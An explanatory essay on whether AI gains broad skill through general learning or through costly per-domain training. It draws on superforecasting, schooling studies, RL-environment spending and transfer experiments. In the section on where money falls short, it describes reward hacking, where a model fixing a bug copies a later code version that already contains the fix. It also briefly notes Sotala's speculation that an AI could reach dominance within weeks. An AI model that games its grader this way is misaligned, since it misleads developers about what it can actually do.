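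The project measured accuracy with Brier scores, on which 0 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, the score is the squared error of the forecast for "yes" plus the squared error of the forecast for "no". An 80% forecast scores 0.08 if the event happens and 1.28 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.5. At the end of the first year, the superforecasters scored 0.25 and the other participants 0.37. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had reached 0.07. Their forecasts of events 300 days away were more accurate than other participants' forecasts of events 100 days away.

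Sotala describes how one of them, Bill Flack, estimated the chance that tests on the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat would find polonium, a radioactive poison. Flack first asked whether polonium could still be detectable after several years, and read about the science until satisfied that it could. Flack next listed ways it could have got there. Israel or Palestinian enemies might have poisoned Arafat, or someone might have contaminated the body later to frame Israel. Each explanation added to the probability of a positive test. Flack then worked out what would have to be true for each one, such as that Israel could obtain polonium and would take the risk.

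Flack could do this without a career in toxicology or Middle Eastern politics because he had a general method for breaking up a question and could quickly learn enough of the relevant facts. An AI system could follow the same method and research all the explanations at the same time, using a separate process for each.

The most famous claim about superforecasters, that they beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to secret information, rests on thin evidence. Sotala traces it to a *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius, who reported that superforecasters had done about 30% better than the average analyst, according to a participant in the project. The intelligence agencies have neither confirmed nor denied the claim, though Tetlock believes it.

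Even if the claim is true, geopolitical forecasting may be an unusually easy place to beat specialists. Tetlock had earlier found that experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. Forecasting could also count as a domain of its own, since superforecasters practised it repeatedly, learned how their forecasts turned out, and distinguished between probabilities as close as 3% and 4%. Their skill applied to many topics but to only one kind of task. So the results show that a general method can sometimes replace specialist knowledge, probably most often where specialists have little useful knowledge.

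### What a year of school does

Schooling is harder to reconcile with the idea that all training is narrow. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 28 studies with 615,812 participants to test whether an extra year of education raises intelligence test scores, or whether intelligent people just stay in education longer. The studies used three designs that try to separate these explanations.

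| Design | Average age when tested | IQ points per extra year | After correcting for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare people with different amounts of education, allowing for their earlier test scores | 63 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Compare people before and after a change in the law on compulsory schooling | 48 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Compare children born on either side of the cutoff date for starting school | 10 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

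Norway added two years of compulsory schooling in the 1960s, but some municipalities made the change before others. Researchers could therefore compare the army intelligence test scores of similar young men with more and less schooling. They estimated that each extra year of school raised IQ by 3.7 points.

The average across all three designs was 3.4 points, or about 0.23 standard deviations. In contrast, the average far-transfer effect of the brain-training programmes was zero after corrections. Schooling studies don't have active control groups, so part of the gain might in principle come from motivation. But enthusiasm for a new activity is unlikely to explain higher scores decades later, and the studies of legal changes found no significant decline in the effect with age.

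The largest estimate is the least certain guide to lasting effects, because Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no studies of school starting dates that followed the children into adulthood. Some of the gain in those studies also came from practice at schoolwork. Scores rose by 6.2 points on tests of material that schools teach directly, such as arithmetic, and by 3.8 points on other tests, which is still a large gain. It isn't clear whether several extra years of school would each add the same amount.

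The best objection is that schools may teach many separate skills without improving general ability, or g. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, studied 1,091 people in Scotland, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at age 11. At about 70 they took ten tests of memory, reasoning, speed and other skills. The researchers compared three statistical models. In the first, education affected test scores only through g. In the second, it affected g and two particular skills. In the third, it had no effect on g and was linked directly to individual tests.

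The third model fitted best. Education had direct links with seven of the ten tests, most strongly with remembering the details of a story. It had no significant link with the other three, which tested holding numbers, letters or positions in mind. The study can't settle the matter, because it covered only one group of people and they weren't randomly assigned to stay in school. But it suggests that education works mainly through the last term of the model above, by supplying practice in many domains at once. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob couldn't test this with their data, because most of the studies they combined reported individual tests and not g.

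Pretraining resembles schooling more than it resembles brain training, because it covers many subjects and teaches skills, such as reading, that help with most of them. Reinforcement learning on a single type of puzzle is more like brain training. But a child arrives at school already able to see, talk and reason, while a language model starts pretraining with random weights. Pretraining therefore has to supply some of what people get from evolution and early childhood, and it might produce general abilities that a year of school can't.

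The Scottish study suggests that pretraining might instead add only separate skills, as defenders of the first position expect. A system with only separate skills could still beat people at most things that people write about. It would be weak in areas that its training text covers badly.

### From human expertise to superhuman machines

Sotala's paper relies on much of the same psychology as Kilov's but draws a very different lesson from it. Kilov argues that intelligence can consist of many specialised skills. Sotala asks what stops human experts from getting better, and whether the same things would stop a machine. He wrote the paper in 2016 and published a revised version in *Physica Scripta* in 2017.

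Sotala defines intelligence much as Chilson and Schwitzgebel do, as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The practical question is then how much better than people a machine could become at learning from small amounts of data which actions further its goals. This definition treats learning as the general ability, so it allows for a system that has no knowledge of cardiology today and is excellent at it next month.

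Sotala argues that experts rely on mental representations and simulation. A mental representation contains what someone knows about a kind of situation, including which cues matter and what usually happens next. Sotala retells a case from the psychologist Gary Klein about a lieutenant whose firefighters were spraying water on a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was too hot and too quiet for a fire of that size. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out just before the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement the lieutenant didn't know about. The lieutenant had learned from years of experience what to expect from a kitchen fire, and this one didn't match.

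When a situation is unfamiliar, recognition isn't enough and the expert has to simulate what might happen. Klein found that people's simulations usually involve only about three causes and six steps. One professor considered inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange, and predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would change after socialism. Unemployment rose more slowly than the professor expected because the government was more cautious about closing factories than it had promised. Less skilled experts considered only two factors and didn't simulate anything.

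Machine-learning systems also learn which cues predict an outcome, so Sotala expects at least some of their internal models to resemble experts' representations. But machines needn't share the human limits on using them:

- **Memory.** A computer simulation can contain thousands of variables, and its designers can inspect and correct each one. The Polish forecast might have improved with the addition of just one, the government's caution.
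- **Attention.** A person who investigates one part of a problem may lose track of the rest. A machine could investigate several parts at once and combine the results. Human forecasters already gain from working in teams, by 0.05 to 0.10 Brier points in the first year of Tetlock's project.
- **Practice.** The Go champion Lee Sedol had been a professional for about 20 years before losing to DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which had trained for perhaps one. Detailed study tires people out, whereas a machine can study many games at the same time.

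Sotala also sees no reason why learning speed should peak at the human level. The width of the birth canal and the brain's energy needs limit the size of human brains, and neither is related to the point at which extra intelligence stops being useful.

This is a good argument that human experts are far from the best possible, but some of the comparisons are less exact than they seem. Adding memory chips to a computer doesn't necessarily give an AI system a better working memory. As Sotala acknowledges, people with good working memories may just be better at separating relevant from irrelevant information, which depends on how a mind works and not how much it can store. Combining very different kinds of knowledge in one simulation may also be much harder than adding variables to a weather model.

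AlphaGo learned faster than Lee Sedol only in the sense that it took less time. It played far more games than any person could, and it learned only Go. A system that learns like this will do best where examples are easy to get. It may struggle in domains where people learn from a handful of cases, which is the weakness Sutskever meant when he complained about how badly models generalize.

Sotala argued that a machine can make up for a shortage of practice by learning from records. Chess players do this when they study a grandmaster's game, guess the next move and check it. A machine could similarly learn about people by predicting what they say and do in online discussions and videos, which is close to what pretraining later turned out to be. Sotala also suggested that a system trained on enough worked proofs might develop superhuman mathematical intuition. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis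 that Alpöge produced with Claude ten years later makes that look like a good guess.

However, records contain only what people did after hearing one argument, not what they would have done after hearing another. Sotala accepts that physics would probably need new experiments, and that a machine's simulation of human behaviour is only as good as its existing understanding of people. The argument is therefore strongest for domains such as mathematics and software, where a machine can check its own work.

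The argument also doesn't depend on far transfer. A machine that learned quickly could acquire each skill separately, as Birch did, and still surpass people at nearly everything. Kilov and Sotala may therefore disagree less than they seem to.

### Limits to prediction

Some critics think greater intelligence will soon stop helping because the world is too unpredictable. Sotala quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that uncertainty grows so fast in long-range forecasts that more computing power becomes useless.

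If the error in a weather forecast doubles every day, making the original measurements twice as accurate would give only one more day of useful forecasts. Making them a thousand times as accurate would give about ten. An AI system with a thousand times the resources of a human forecaster might therefore forecast only slightly further ahead.

Sotala agrees that such limits exist but doubts that people are close to them in most domains. Weather forecasting was once largely guesswork. It became a high-validity domain, one with stable links between observable cues and outcomes, after meteorologists developed better theories. Individual behaviour may be becoming more predictable too. Even the fairly crude software of 2015 could use people's Facebook "likes" to judge their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends did.

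A capable system also doesn't need to foresee everything. Chess experts can't plan a whole game before the first move, but they beat novices because they respond better to each new position. Similarly, an AI system might fail to predict a terrorist attack but still predict the reaction to it better than anyone else.

In the preprint of his paper, Sotala went further and treated it as plausible that an AI system could rise to dominance within days or weeks. The abstract of the revised version leaves this out and concludes only that AI could improve substantially on human intelligence. The more modest conclusion is better supported, because the lack of a known minimum time for such a rise does not show that it could happen in a week.

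Limits to prediction weaken the claim that AI will surpass people at everything. No AI can be superhuman at calling fair coin tosses, and the prices of individual shares may be nearly as unpredictable. But people and machines would tie in such domains, so these limits give no reason to think people would stay ahead in any domain.

### The comparison with apes

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defends the second position with an argument from evolution. He sees intelligence as a general ability to find actions that bring about a chosen result. Natural selection shaped human brains for problems such as finding food and dealing with rivals, yet people can also do algebra and build rockets. If each skill needed its own specialised machinery, it would be hard to explain how people acquired so many that their ancestors never used.

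Yudkowsky also argues that a modest number of improvements in how an AI system works might produce large gains in many domains. The human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet people can do far more with it. Sotala reports Yudkowsky's argument from 2013 that size can't be the whole explanation. Selection can change brain size quickly, so if size were enough, people would probably have evolved from apes much faster. Some of the change must therefore have been in how the brain works.

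Getting to the Moon took accumulated knowledge as well as brainpower. Human brains were much the same 20,000 years ago, when nobody could read, and most of what a modern engineer can do comes from knowledge that other people discovered and wrote down, one subject at a time. But culture can't be the whole explanation. Sotala cites Bostrom's point that other animals don't reach human abilities even after intensive training by people. Something about human brains lets them absorb culture, and it works for law as well as for engineering.

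So the comparison is good evidence that a general ability to learn can exist, and that small changes to a brain can have large effects. It is weaker evidence about AI systems, because evolution has produced only one species with abilities like these, and developers don't know which changes were responsible. A language model also gets a large share of human culture from its training data, so it might match people across many subjects without having the general ability that people needed to create those subjects.

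### Whether skills in one network work together

A model with many superhuman skills might not be able to combine them. For example, a model could write CUDA kernels (small programs for graphics chips) better than any human programmer, yet that skill might work like a narrow tool attached to the rest of the model. The model could give the tool a job and use the result, but the tool couldn't draw deeply on anything else the model knew.

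Alternatively, the model might write good kernels because it has learned broadly useful strategies, such as finding the slowest step in a process and fixing that first, and combines them with its knowledge of chips. It could apply the same strategies to running a warehouse after very little practice. If so, becoming superhuman at one task would help with many others.

Developers could test which description is better by training a small, generally weak model to imitate the large model's kernels. If the small model did just as well, the skill would be separable from general ability. If it kept failing until it was capable in many other areas, the skill would probably depend on those other abilities.

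Some researchers who expect broadly superhuman AI think that the skills developers train most heavily still seem separate from a model's other abilities, but that models connect their skills better as they become more capable. The evidence for this trend is weak. Some models can describe habits they acquired in training without being told about them, but a model might correctly describe itself as good at writing kernels and still be unable to use that skill in other tasks. Success at a seemingly new task is also hard to interpret. A model that can work out where a photograph was taken may look impressively general, but its developer may have trained it on millions of photographs labeled with their locations.

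Poor integration might not keep AI systems narrow for long. A superb programmer can write a program to schedule trains or analyse a blood test, so skill at programming can make a system better at many tasks it never practised. This works only for tasks that someone can turn into a program, but there are a great many of those. Developers can also make up for weak connections between skills by giving a system more training data and a better memory, and by running many copies in parallel. The resulting system might have Cedar's scores even though its developers achieved them the way Birch's did.

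## The case that breadth must be bought one skill at a time

Birch's developer trained it in each domain in turn, and by the end of the year it beat the best people at all three tasks without any transfer between them. The third position is that real AI systems will become broad in this way. Its supporters can accept the training trials' findings about narrow skills, but they add that a company with enough money can train a machine in thousands of skills, far more than any person has time to learn.

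### Deep and contingent worlds

AI models' scores on very different tests tend to rise together. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes two ways this could happen. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, a model has many separate abilities, and work on one does nothing for the others. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all the abilities at once.

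If a school's marks go up in all ten subjects, we can't tell from the marks alone whether the pupils are sleeping better or the school has hired ten better teachers.

AI systems have gained skills both one at a time and many at once. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, while early large language models overtook specialised systems at many language tasks after pretraining alone.

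Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent world, partly because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models were then very good at that work but not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence. Claude's part in Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests that the gap has since closed, but perhaps only because Anthropic paid to close it. In a contingent world, Epoch AI argues, "Every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for." AI could still improve at nearly everything, but only while developers could afford to keep working on all of it.

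### A simple cost model

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose there are N domains, and training a system to a superhuman level in any one of them costs c if it starts from nothing. Once the system has mastered its first domain, transfer saves a share t of the cost of each of the others:

total = c + (N − 1) × c × (1 − t)

With 1,000 domains at $1 million each, the totals are:

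| Transfer share, t | Cost of the first domain | Cost of the other 999 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | $999 million | $1,000 million |
| 0.5 | $1 million | $499.5 million | $500.5 million |
| 0.99 | $1 million | about $10 million | about $11 million |

The value of t is at or near 0 in a contingent world and near 1 in a deep world. The cost differs about ninetyfold between them, but a large AI company could afford any of these totals. If each domain cost $1 billion, breadth would cost $1 trillion without transfer and about $11 billion with t at 0.99. Whether anyone could build such a broad system would then depend on transfer.

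The model leaves out a lot, starting with differences in cost between domains. If 900 domains cost $1 million each and the other 100 cost $100 million each, the total without transfer is $10.9 billion, and the expensive 100 account for more than 90% of it. Transfer also varies, since training in contract law should help more with tax law than with surgery, and it may increase as a system learns more. If the first domain cost $1 million, the second half as much, the third a third as much, and so on, all 1,000 would cost only about $7.5 million. But t can also be negative, when training in one domain makes a system worse at another. Some skills also go out of date, so a developer may have to pay for training in tax law again every year.

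### What developers are buying

A realistic value for c depends on what it takes to train one skill. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for an Epoch AI newsletter in early 2026, and they describe the industry's main product, the reinforcement learning environment. This is a setting in which a model can act, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. The model gets a task, for example making a table of revenue by region, and a grader compares the result with a reference solution.

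Many kinds of work have no single right answer, so experts write a rubric, a list of criteria for good work. *Feeding the machine* (Dzieza and Field, 2025) describes one from a medical benchmark that OpenAI released. A user asks about an unresponsive neighbour, and the model earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria. An expert may spend ten hours or more on one rubric. ForkLog's *Office AI* reports that about a fifth of the contractors at Labelbox, which supplies experts to OpenAI, earn over $90 an hour, which comes to over $900 in pay for ten hours' work.

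Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack might cost $300,000. Mechanize, a company that sells environments, estimates that developers also spend about $2,400 on computing for each task.

These prices allow a rough guess at c. Suppose a domain needs one $300,000 environment, 500 tasks at $1,000 each, and $1.2 million of computing, for a total of $2 million. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) counts more than 800 occupations in the United States. If nothing transferred between them, training a system for all of them at $2 million each would cost about $1.6 billion. The guess of 500 tasks could easily be far too low. But if each occupation needed ten times as much of everything, the total would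 be $16 billion, still less than the roughly $19 billion that Barber and Denain give as OpenAI's projected spending on research computing in 2026.

Developers already spend on something like this scale. Investors and industry insiders gave Dzieza and Field rough estimates of over $10 billion in spending on training data of all kinds in 2025, most of it by about five companies. ForkLog puts OpenAI's planned spending on experts and environments at about $1 billion in 2025 and $8 billion in 2030. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025. Its actual spending may have started much lower. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions a year on environments for coding and computer use. Both figures are well below the $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on computing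 to train its models in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Spending grew quickly in 2026. Mercor, which Foody co-founded, pays experts to write tasks and grade models' answers. The research firm Sacra reports that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of the year, about 70% more than in all of 2025, and estimates that its customers were spending at a rate of $3 billion a year by the end of October. Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that the leading AI companies have bought most of this work so far. The Information found that the annual rate at Handshake, a rival, had risen from $550 million in January to nearly $1 billion within months. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays an estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American suppliers.

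### Why the spending fits both worlds

Developers' purchases of human data seem to suggest that models must be trained on each skill separately. A model that has learned mathematics and accounting should be able to fill in a tax return without separate training in tax law. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist whom Dzieza and Field interviewed, argues that if models generalised as their developers hope, they would need less human data as they improved. Instead, developers are buying more data than ever, and for increasingly specific uses.

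But a developer in a deep world might spend just as much. Suppose a $1,000 task improves a model's work in one domain by an amount worth $1,200. The developer makes a small profit. If the same task also improves nine other domains by half as much, it is worth $6,600, and the developer will want many more like it. Transfer lowers the cost of improving each extra domain but also raises the value of each task, so total spending could rise or fall.

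Buyers do seem to expect some transfer. One researcher told Barber and Denain that tasks should draw on common skills, and the founder of an environment company said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but carry over less well to other abilities. Finding out how far training in one domain helps in others requires experiments. The cost of adding one more domain to an already capable model would also be evidence, since it should fall towards zero in a deep world and stay roughly level in a contingent one. But companies guard the details of their training closely, so outsiders can't see that cost.

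### Where money may not be enough

Even a rich developer needs a way to tell good work from bad. Law is popular with buyers of training data, but legal work is harder to check than software. Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer of the developer Cohere, told Dzieza and Field that reinforcement learning "wants one reward function" and works poorly when several conflicting values matter at once.

Models also find ways to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. A model asked to fix a bug might look up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and said it took many rounds of revision to achieve.

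A model must also succeed occasionally before it can improve, because if every attempt fails, there is no successful strategy to reinforce. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. So a developer can't use this method to teach a model a skill if it fails every time. The first successes have to come from pretraining, from examples that experts provide, or from skills the model learned elsewhere. This is a problem for a strict version of the third position, because skills trained separately may still depend on broad learning.

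It is also unclear how far skills trained one at a time can exceed human ones. When a program can check the answer, a model can surpass the best people through trial and error, as happened in Go. When experts write the grading criteria, the model may improve only up to the best work those experts would recognise. That work could still be better than anything they could produce, since judging a speech is easier than giving one, but the model won't necessarily outperform them at every skill.

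### Learning quickly instead of knowing everything

A developer who can't prepare a system for every task might try to build one that learns new tasks quickly. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) proposes this as the goal of the whole field. Its coauthors include Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks.

Goldfeder and colleagues first argue that human intelligence is not general. Like Moravec, they say that evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, and that even the best human chess player is poor by a computer's standard. They think people feel general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every computable environment. They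 call the brain general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

The reply seems correct but not very important for forecasting. Nobody wants to solve most possible problems, such as memorising a trillion random digits. The relevant breadth is across tasks that people care about, and people can learn a great many of those.

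The same point weakens their use of the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method beats the others when averaged over all possible problems. A method can do well only if it suits the problems it is used on. But useful tasks have more in common than a random sample of possible problems would. Many of them involve language, arithmetic, or cause and effect, so one method might suit most of them.

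Their more practical argument is that tasks compete for a network's limited capacity, so training on several at once can make it worse at some. They expect a system that must both predict protein shapes and fold laundry to do worse at each than a specialist would. Their example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-prediction system. They make an exception for systems with specialised parts, and some large models already send each input to only a subset of their parameters. This is a large exception, because one product could then contain all the specialists, much like Kilov's archipelago.

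Instead of generality, they want *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do and also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills.

In the cost model, faster learning lowers c. If a system could learn each domain for $10,000 instead of $1 million, all 1,000 would cost $10 million even with no transfer. That is slightly less than the total with t at 0.99 and the original c. A system with entirely separate skills could therefore be as cheap to broaden as one with almost complete transfer.

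Fast learning would also let people wait to pay for a skill until they needed it. An insurer that needed an expert in nineteenth-century shipping law could have the system learn the subject that week. The system would then be weak at tasks too rare to interest a developer only until somebody needed them done.

Fast learning and transfer are hard to separate. If training in 500 domains makes a system learn the next one faster, its skill at learning has transferred, but nothing has transferred if it learns faster only because engineers found a better algorithm. A system may also appear to learn shipping law in an hour because it had already trained on something very similar. The AI researcher François Chollet therefore takes a system's prior knowledge and experience into account when judging how efficiently it learns. Goldfeder and colleagues consider his definition of intelligence the closest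 to their own.

### What this position predicts

If developers must train AI on each skill separately, weak areas should improve roughly in order of commercial value and ease of checking. Bookkeeping is valuable and easy to check, so it should improve early. Negotiating a merger is worth more, but nobody can easily tell whether a different approach would have got a better price. Settling a quarrel between neighbours earns little and is hard to grade, so it should improve much later.

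The first position predicts that large gaps will last. The second predicts that AI will get better at settling quarrels as its general ability rises, even if nobody trains it for that. The third predicts that a gap should close once someone finds it worth paying to close and has a way to check the work.

Developers have so far bought in the expected order, starting with mathematics and coding and then moving to office work such as filing expense reports. One founder told Barber and Denain that AI companies concentrate on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". In late 2025, suppliers told Dzieza and Field that software engineering was still the largest field, followed by finance and consulting. These purchases would support the third position only if models' abilities improved in the same order, and did so only after the purchases.

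On this view, breadth also depends on continued investment. If investment fell, developers would probably drop the least profitable domains first, and progress there would stop while it continued elsewhere.

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra describes a future in which AI is extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment, but a persistent gap between training and the real world limits its effects. Millidge thinks this is unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation in practice.

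Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that no developer has trained for, to see whether scores on them rise with the rest. This is hard because outsiders don't know what the training covered. People also tend to notice the tests that the best models fail, so a search for neglected tasks would turn up weak areas even in a deep world. A fairer test would use tasks chosen before anyone knew how models did on them, and keep them private so that developers couldn't train on them.

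## Does training in one domain improve a model in others?

The three positions differ on what would happen to Cedar's skill at contract law if its developer trained it only on mathematics. Researchers can test this more cleanly on language models than on people, because they can copy a model, train each copy differently and give all the copies the same tests. In these experiments, training in one domain often improves others, sometimes by a lot, but much of the improvement seems to come from abilities the model already had.

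### How a model learns from checked answers

Most of the experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, usually with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For example, a model asked to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 is rewarded if its final answer is 5,050.

1. The model writes several attempts, say eight. It chooses each word partly at random, so the attempts differ.
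2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, 5,050. A correct attempt gets a reward r of 1 and a wrong one gets 0.
3. The algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of its group. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

A = (r − average) / standard deviation

4. It then adjusts the model's weights so that the words in attempts with a positive A become more likely and the words in the others become less likely.

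If two of the eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an A of about 1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transferability for General Reasoning* that the same happens if all eight are right, so a problem can also be too easy to learn from.

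The program checks only the answer, but the algorithm reinforces everything in a successful attempt. One attempt might pair 1 with 100 and 2 with 99. Another might add the numbers one by one and then check the total. So the model can learn general habits, such as checking its work, along with methods for adding numbers. Those habits might help it in other domains.

In imitation training, which researchers call supervised fine-tuning, a stronger "teacher" model writes out full solutions to the same problems, and the student model learns to predict them word by word, as it did with ordinary text in pretraining. The student copies the teacher's methods, whereas in reinforcement learning it practises its own.

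### The basic experiment

To measure transfer, researchers test a model in several domains, train it in one, and see how its scores change in the others.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 publicly available models that were good at mathematics. For most models, their gains in mathematics had not carried over to other domains, but gains carried over more consistently in models trained by reinforcement learning than in those trained by imitation. The models also differed in size and training data, so the researchers then ran a controlled comparison. They trained two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion weights, on the same mathematics problems, one by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating correct solutions from a larger Qwen model.

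| Average score (%) | Mathematics | Other reasoning, such as science and coding | Other tasks, such as conversation and following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| After imitation training | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

The paper gives the second figure in the last row as 60.0, but the four underlying scores average 51.0. Even so, the copy trained only on mathematics by reinforcement learning improved in all three groups. The copy trained by imitation lost more than half its score on the last group.

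Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index:

transferability = 100 × (average relative gain elsewhere) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

For the reinforcement learning copy, the index was about 80 for other reasoning and 29 for other tasks. The 80 depends heavily on one planning test, ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, later tested the same starting model and got 54.3%. With that starting score, the index for other reasoning would be about 14. The model could probably do most of these planning tasks before training, and something about the first test's setup lowered its score.

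Without ACPBench, the average of the other three reasoning tests still rose from 36.6% to 46.2%, so the transfer was real but much smaller than the index suggests. The imitation copy averaged only 37.5% on those three.

### Some domains gain from almost anything

Training in domains other than mathematics may also transfer. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained each copy of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 problems from one of four domains. The logic problems were "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which the solver must work out which islanders always tell the truth and which always lie. The table gives each copy's gain in percentage points.

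| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Mathematics scores rose by at least 18 points whatever the model trained on. Logic and puzzle scores rose mostly when the model trained on those tasks directly. The copy trained on logic solved 98% of the logic problems, while the others solved about a third or less.

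The science gains are harder to interpret. The test, GPQA, is multiple choice with four options, so random guessing should score about 25%. The model started at about 10%, so it must often have failed to give its answer in an accepted format. Part of the gain may come from fixing this formatting problem.

The order of training also mattered. A copy of the model trained only on science scored 38.3% on the science test. Further training on mathematics lowered its score to 25.4%, but a copy trained on mathematics and then science scored 40.8%. Mixing the domains avoided some of the harm from training on them one after another. Yang, Wang and colleagues' model scored 63.8% on logic after training on science, then mathematics, then logic, but 95.4% after training on all three together.

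The evidence conflicts on which training domain most improves a model in others. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which calculates statistical guarantees about accuracy, reports that mathematics was the most useful of four training domains. Training on one domain and testing on another showed an improvement over the starting model in nine of the 12 pairings. The worst result was a loss of 4.0 points in mathematics after training on SQL, a language for querying databases. In contrast, Yang, Liu and colleagues found that mathematics was among the least useful of six training domains. Training on tables raised scores on a test of simulation by 14.6 points, while the same amount of training on mathematics raised them by 5.0.

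The two studies used different data and tests, so both results may be right. Yang, Liu and colleagues also offer a way to predict transfer without guessing which subjects are alike. Each batch of training problems pushes the model's weights in some direction. If problems about tables and simulation push the weights in similar directions, a training step on one should also improve performance on the other, at least slightly. When the researchers used this similarity to choose what to train on next, average accuracy was 1.6 to 2.8 points higher than with other ways of choosing.

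### A control group for machines

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) report some of the clearest positive transfer. They also started with Qwen3-4B-Base and trained one copy on 5,000 competition mathematics problems, almost none of which involved programming. Its score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, rose from 58.5% to 82.9%.

They trained another copy only on open-ended chat requests. These had no correct answers, so a second model, trained on people's preferences, scored each reply. This copy's score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 71.6% to 79.2%, almost as high as the 79.8% scored by the copy trained on mathematics.

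Better formatting can't explain much of this improvement. On MATH500, only 1.8% of answers initially had correct reasoning but bad formatting, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20% for both copies.

The chat copy can serve as an active control group for the mathematics copy, as drama lessons might for music lessons. Mathematics training improved the programming score by 24.4 points and chat training improved it by 23.8, so almost none of the gain was specific to mathematics. The results of Yang, Wang and colleagues look similar in this respect. Training on logic puzzles improved the mathematics score by 24.2 points, nearly as much as the 25.7 points gained from training on mathematics itself.

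Both copies really did reason better, so the result can't be due to enthusiasm or extra effort, which might explain it in a human trial. The gain probably comes from something that many kinds of training share, such as learning to work through a problem in steps before answering.

Transfer to open-ended conversation was weaker. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge compares one model's replies with another's, the mathematics copy won 29.9% of the time and the chat copy 61.2%. A model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many questions, from many subjects but all with checkable answers, won only 30.3%. Training on more subjects didn't make up for the lack of practice at conversation.

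### The same lessons, opposite results

Most of the detailed results above come from Qwen models. To test whether they hold for other models, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model of similar size, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, though some of the changes were tiny.

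| Test (score, %) | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500: mathematics | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| CodeContests: contest programming | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| ACPBench: planning | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| MC-TACO: common sense about time | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| ToolUse: using software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval: following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

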